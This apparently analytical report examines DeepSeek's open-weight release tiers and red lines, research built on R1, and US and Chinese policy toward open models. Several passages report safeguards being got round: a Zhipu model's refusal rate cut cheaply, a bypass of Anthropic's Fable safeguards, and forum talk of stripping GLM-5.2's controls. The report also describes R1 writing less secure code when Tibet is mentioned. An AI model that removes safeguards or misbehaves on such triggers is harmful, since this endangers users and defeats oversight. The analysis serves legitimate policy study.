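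DeepSeek took its five red lines, the levels of danger it is not willing to cross, from a framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Guancha explains that the red lines depend on where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that at L2, DeepSeek must also prefer protections that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages.

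程 also lists licence and acceptable-use terms covering the identified harms among the measures for open weights. The MIT License contains no such terms, so DeepSeek would have to use a different licence for some models or rely on terms that bind only the users of its own service.

If the rule had applied earlier, V4 Pro 0813 would probably have been L1 in every area, based on Concordia's comparison. The April version might have reached L2, because it roughly matched the best open-weight models of the time. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for presenting V4, the model looked close to the best closed models, and therefore close to L3, but on CAISI's suite it was far below them. Companies usually want their models to look strong, but under this rule a weaker result makes release easier.

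### When small steps add up

A known weakness of judging each release by its marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose DeepSeek and three other companies take turns releasing ten open-weight models, each 40 points better at hacking than the last on CAISI's scale. A 40-point gain raises the odds of success by about 25%. If the model available at the start completes a certain break-in 10% of the time, the first new release completes it 12% of the time, and its developer can honestly say that it added little. The same is true of each of the next nine releases. But together the ten releases add 400 points, which multiplies the odds by nine and raises the success rate to 50%.

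DeepSeek's tiers alone would not prevent this. Each model would be slightly better than the best open-weight model and, if closed models stayed well ahead, would count as L2. The red-line analysis could prevent it if the line stayed fixed. If DeepSeek set the line at a 40% success rate, the ninth model would cross it, however small its improvement over the eighth. DeepSeek seems to have recognized the problem, since 程 reports that the company's risk estimates must include a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one.

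The protection is still incomplete because the red line applies only to DeepSeek. If another company releases the ninth model, a DeepSeek model just below it becomes L1 and needs no red-line analysis. DeepSeek could reasonably argue that holding it back would achieve little, and its competitors could argue the same about their own next models. According to Guancha, two competitors, Alibaba and Tencent, recently said they would reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models, which would slow the rise if they succeed.

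Progress in closed models has a similar effect. A model that matched GPT-5.5 when GPT-5.5 was the leading closed model would have been L3. Once closed models have moved well beyond that level, the same weights fall to L2, even though their capacity for harm has not changed. At L2, DeepSeek still requires a red-line analysis but does not explicitly require a documented margin.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a red line had moved. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of how close a model comes to a line, ChinaTechNews reports. The ethics committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own teams, including products and operations, and 刘 reports that outside experts join only when necessary. DeepSeek does require a model's evaluators to be organisationally independent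 of the people who release it, and each model's public description must summarise the test results and give reasons for the release. Readers could use the summary to check whether a model scored higher than its predecessor, but not how close DeepSeek thought it had come to a red line. To make that possible, DeepSeek would have to publish the lines and margins or let an outside evaluator confirm them, preferably one other than Concordia, which helped write the framework and has worked for DeepSeek.

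## What wider access gives, and how governments have responded

Supporters often say that open weights democratize AI. That can mean that more people can build on the models, that more people can inspect them, or that power over AI becomes less concentrated. DeepSeek's releases strongly support the claim about building and partly support the one about inspection, but the claim about power is still disputed.

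### Building on the models

R1 shows the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, hid its reasoning, so outsiders could study little beyond its answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 breaks a problem down, reaches an interim answer and then reconsiders it, often going over the same reasoning several times. Accuracy rose with longer reasoning up to a point, then fell. Capping the length of the reasoning saved a lot of computation with little loss of accuracy. R1 also reasoned for longer about moral questions in English than in Chinese, and expressed different values in the two languages.

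Much of this research depended more on visible reasoning than on open weights. Google's Gemini 2.5, for example, showed its reasoning even though Google kept the weights private. Open weights make such work easier to repeat, because other teams can still run the original R1 after DeepSeek replaced it on its own service.

Open weights also let other people change the model. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom first tested the six small models that DeepSeek had released with R1. On multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, four of the six did worse than the Qwen and Llama models they came from. The 14-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 91.6% to 81.9%. The 8-billion-weight Llama model improved from 69.2% to 76.5%, perhaps because DeepSeek's training samples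 included a lot of Chinese.

The team then fine-tuned R1 and all six small models on about 50,000 samples. Some samples taught the models to handle risky requests, and others contained worked reasoning to keep the models from getting worse at mathematics. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose by 10.7 percentage points and refusals of risky questions by 18.4 points, with no significant loss of reasoning ability. Harmful answers fell by only 1.5 points, but they were already fairly rare, at 0.9% to 7.1% for the small models. China Unicom published the safer versions for anyone to use.

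The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on censored topics. The original model often avoided questions about subjects such as Taiwan's status or the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, or answered with the Chinese government's position. Perplexity had experts list about 300 such topics, then collected some 40,000 prompts about them for the training. In February 2025 it released the result as R1 1776, with open weights, and reported that the retraining had not reduced the model's reasoning ability.

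Neither China Unicom nor Perplexity needed DeepSeek's permission to modify R1, and they disagreed about what would improve it. China Unicom's test includes "violation of values", a category that in Chinese regulation covers political content, while Perplexity wanted the model to discuss politics freely. The freedom to remove safety training also lets people add it or correct a developer's choices. This helps a hospital that wants a safer R1, but it doesn't stop criminals from misusing the model.

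### Inspecting the models

CAISI tested V4 Pro on its own hardware, so it could use unpublished test questions without showing them to DeepSeek, knew exactly which version it was testing, and could rule out any effect from filters on DeepSeek's servers. An outside evaluator of a closed model usually has to trust the developer on these points.

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported a flaw in R1 that ordinary tests would probably have missed. Its researchers asked a downloaded copy to write programs. About 19% of the programs had serious security weaknesses when the prompt mentioned nothing politically sensitive, compared with about 27% when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental effect of DeepSeek's training than deliberate sabotage.

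CrowdStrike found this only because its testers thought to mention Tibet. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, so testers still have to guess what might trigger bad behaviour. Even a known problem can come back. Rager and colleagues found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) that a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 discussed censored subjects freely, but a compressed copy again refused some requests in line with Chinese government positions. Many companies compress models to run them more cheaply, so they should test the copy they use.

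Outsiders can use the weights to test what the model does, but they can learn little from them about how DeepSeek made it. The weights don't include the training data, and outsiders cannot determine from them whether DeepSeek trained the model on the outputs of American models, as US officials allege.

### Who gains power

Shortly after R1 came out, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it showed open models overtaking proprietary ones, rather than China overtaking the United States. He said DeepSeek had built on open work that others had published. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that same month that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed and that open source wasn't the company's top priority. OpenAI released its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025.

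LeCun's prediction has not come true so far, since the best closed models were still months ahead in 2026. But open models can spread power without being the best, if they are good enough that people do not need the leading companies.

Two American think tanks argue that restricting access would backfire. Their main example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that this may have been right as a temporary restriction, but argues that a lasting one would let a few companies and government agencies decide who may use AI and how it answers. It argues that lasting restriction would also draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems, at a time when the Trump administration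 was proposing to cut $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency.

R Street's *Model Panic* argues that a company can control access to its model but not to what the model can do. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software with several older open-weight models working together. This weakens the case for restriction less than it seems to, because the firms were searching software in which Mythos had already found flaws, and flaws are easier to find when you know roughly where to look. Still, determined teams could clearly get part of the same ability from models that were already public.

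Publishing a model's weights lets other people run and change it, but doesn't give them the means to make the next one. A company that builds on V4 Pro and wants a much better model in a year must hope that DeepSeek publishes one, switch to another developer, or find the money and chips to train its own. The developer's country may also gain influence. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that cheap open models speed up the use of AI in Chinese factories, and that the resulting data could give China an advantage even if American models keep scoring higher.

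### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the US House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*. They argue that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese models as they once depended on cheap network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion removing.

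Chinese models are popular. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the chairmen's main figures. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year from the leading site for open models, and the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer discovered it.

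The evidence that companies are locked in is weaker. DoorDash told the committees that it had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on running them. One of these could take up to six months to replace, but DoorDash could replace most of the others almost immediately. Equipment installed on thousands of phone masts would be hard to replace that quickly. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid any Chinese developer, and Airbnb runs the models through American providers. The chairmen reply that models are harder to trace than equipment because people can rename them and build them into other products, and the Anysphere case supports this.

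They also warn that new licences require some large businesses to negotiate separate terms. This is a risk with some Chinese models, but not with those DeepSeek has already released under the MIT License.

The chairmen cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects, as CrowdStrike had found with R1. They also describe a new open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese company known abroad as Z.AI. An American AI developer judged in September that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Someone had cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

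In the foreword, the chairmen cite public reports that the attacker behind a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks in September and October 2026 used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. No earlier case has come as close to serious harm from one of DeepSeek's models. But this kind of tool can work with a downloaded model or with DeepSeek's paid service, and it isn't clear which the attacker used, so the case may not be evidence against releasing the weights.

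The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and keep them out of federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. They also want companies to record which models their products contain, and a programme to build American open-weight models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, they asked the president to give American developers of such models access to federal computers and to direct agencies to buy their products.

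### Open weights or Chinese weights

The chairmen support American open weights, which shows that much of their complaint is about where the models come from. Objecting to a model's origin is easy to confuse with objecting to its open release because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but the two objections call for different remedies.

| Objection | Would American open-weight models avoid it? | Would keeping Chinese weights closed avoid it? |
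|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can strip the safeguards | No | Largely, if the provider monitors use |
| Training may have left political bias or insecure code | They would avoid Chinese state influence, but not every hidden flaw | No, and outsiders could check less |
| Customers depend on a Chinese developer | Yes | No, they would depend on its servers too |
| Users' data may reach China | Yes | No, a downloaded copy on American servers already avoids this |

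An American model as good at hacking as Zhipu's would be just as dangerous once somebody had spent a few thousand dollars removing its safeguards. The best defence of the chairmen's position is that attackers can already download the Chinese model, so an equally capable American one would add little risk. That defence would no longer apply if the programme succeeded and American open-weight models became the most capable, because they would then be more dangerous than the models already available.

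### What governments have done

The first American restrictions applied to government devices. By 11 February 2025, three weeks after R1's release, Texas, New York and Virginia had banned DeepSeek on them, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Banning the app keeps officials' data off DeepSeek's servers but has little to do with open weights.

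The Department of Homeland Security went further in July 2026, when it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had. The government published the order in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology. So it would probably apply to an American company's software built on V4 Pro, even if no data left the United States. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems.

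Congress has considered both promoting American models and excluding Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that moved forward in September and would encourage the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Senate's draft defence budget would ban the Pentagon from using models from DeepSeek and nine other Chinese companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the ban would also cover models substantially derived from those companies' models by fine-tuning, compression or distillation.

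That clause would be hard to enforce. R1 1776 would be an easy case because Perplexity disclosed its origin. But DeepSeek invited everyone to train on R1's outputs, and a developer who did so without disclosing it could produce a model whose weights give no clear sign of it.

The Trump administration has also discussed requiring companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. Under the plan described in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a company such as Airbnb would have to post this on its website. The aim was to discourage use of the models without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing, though it was unclear in mid-November whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would help customers who care where a model comes from, but it would not deter criminals, who would ignore the requirement.

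American software companies have reasons to resist stricter rules. In early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

China's government may also restrict exports of these models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The DeepSeek weights already online should therefore be exempt, but the company might need a licence to publish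 a new model that falls under the controls. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

The claim that open weights take power away from governments may be only partly true. Neither Washington nor Beijing can recall a model that people have already downloaded, but Beijing could decide whether DeepSeek releases its next one.

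### What happened in June 2026

Events in June 2026 tested restriction by one country. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with additional safeguards. Three days later Amazon told the White House about a way around those safeguards. The government responded with export controls barring all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found the ban too complicated to apply user by user and withdrew both models worldwide, for 18 days by R Street's count.

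Within days, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT License, on 13 June according to R Street, though sources differ on the date. R Street says GLM-5.2 comes within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. It also reports that people on Russian-language hacking forums were soon discussing how to remove the model's safety controls. R Street concludes that American restrictions simply send users to Chinese models.

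Zhipu must have been working on GLM-5.2 long before the withdrawal, because a model like it takes months to develop, although the timing made its release look like a consequence. Zhipu's founder used the opportunity to criticise the American restrictions. Eighteen days was too short to show whether customers switched for good. The three most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in October were Chinese, but their low prices could explain that even without the restrictions.

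GLM-5.2 was not a full replacement for Mythos, because the leading open-weight models still trailed closed ones on cyber skills, as AISI had found. The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos therefore affected hackers who needed the very best model, but made little difference to those who needed only a strong one. Defenders lost access to both models too.

The episode supports Stimson's argument about dependence more clearly than R Street's about markets. Customers around the world lost two of the most advanced American models because of a decision in Washington, while anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 could keep using it. But this is also a drawback of open weights, because no government could have withdrawn GLM-5.2 if someone had found a serious problem with it.

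The September assessment of Zhipu's newer model gives a rough idea of how much time such restrictions can provide. If the assessment was right, an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools about five months after Anthropic announced it, within the period that AISI's estimates implied. The United States can use those months to repair software, but it cannot extend that time much unless Chinese developers also hold back their most dangerous models.
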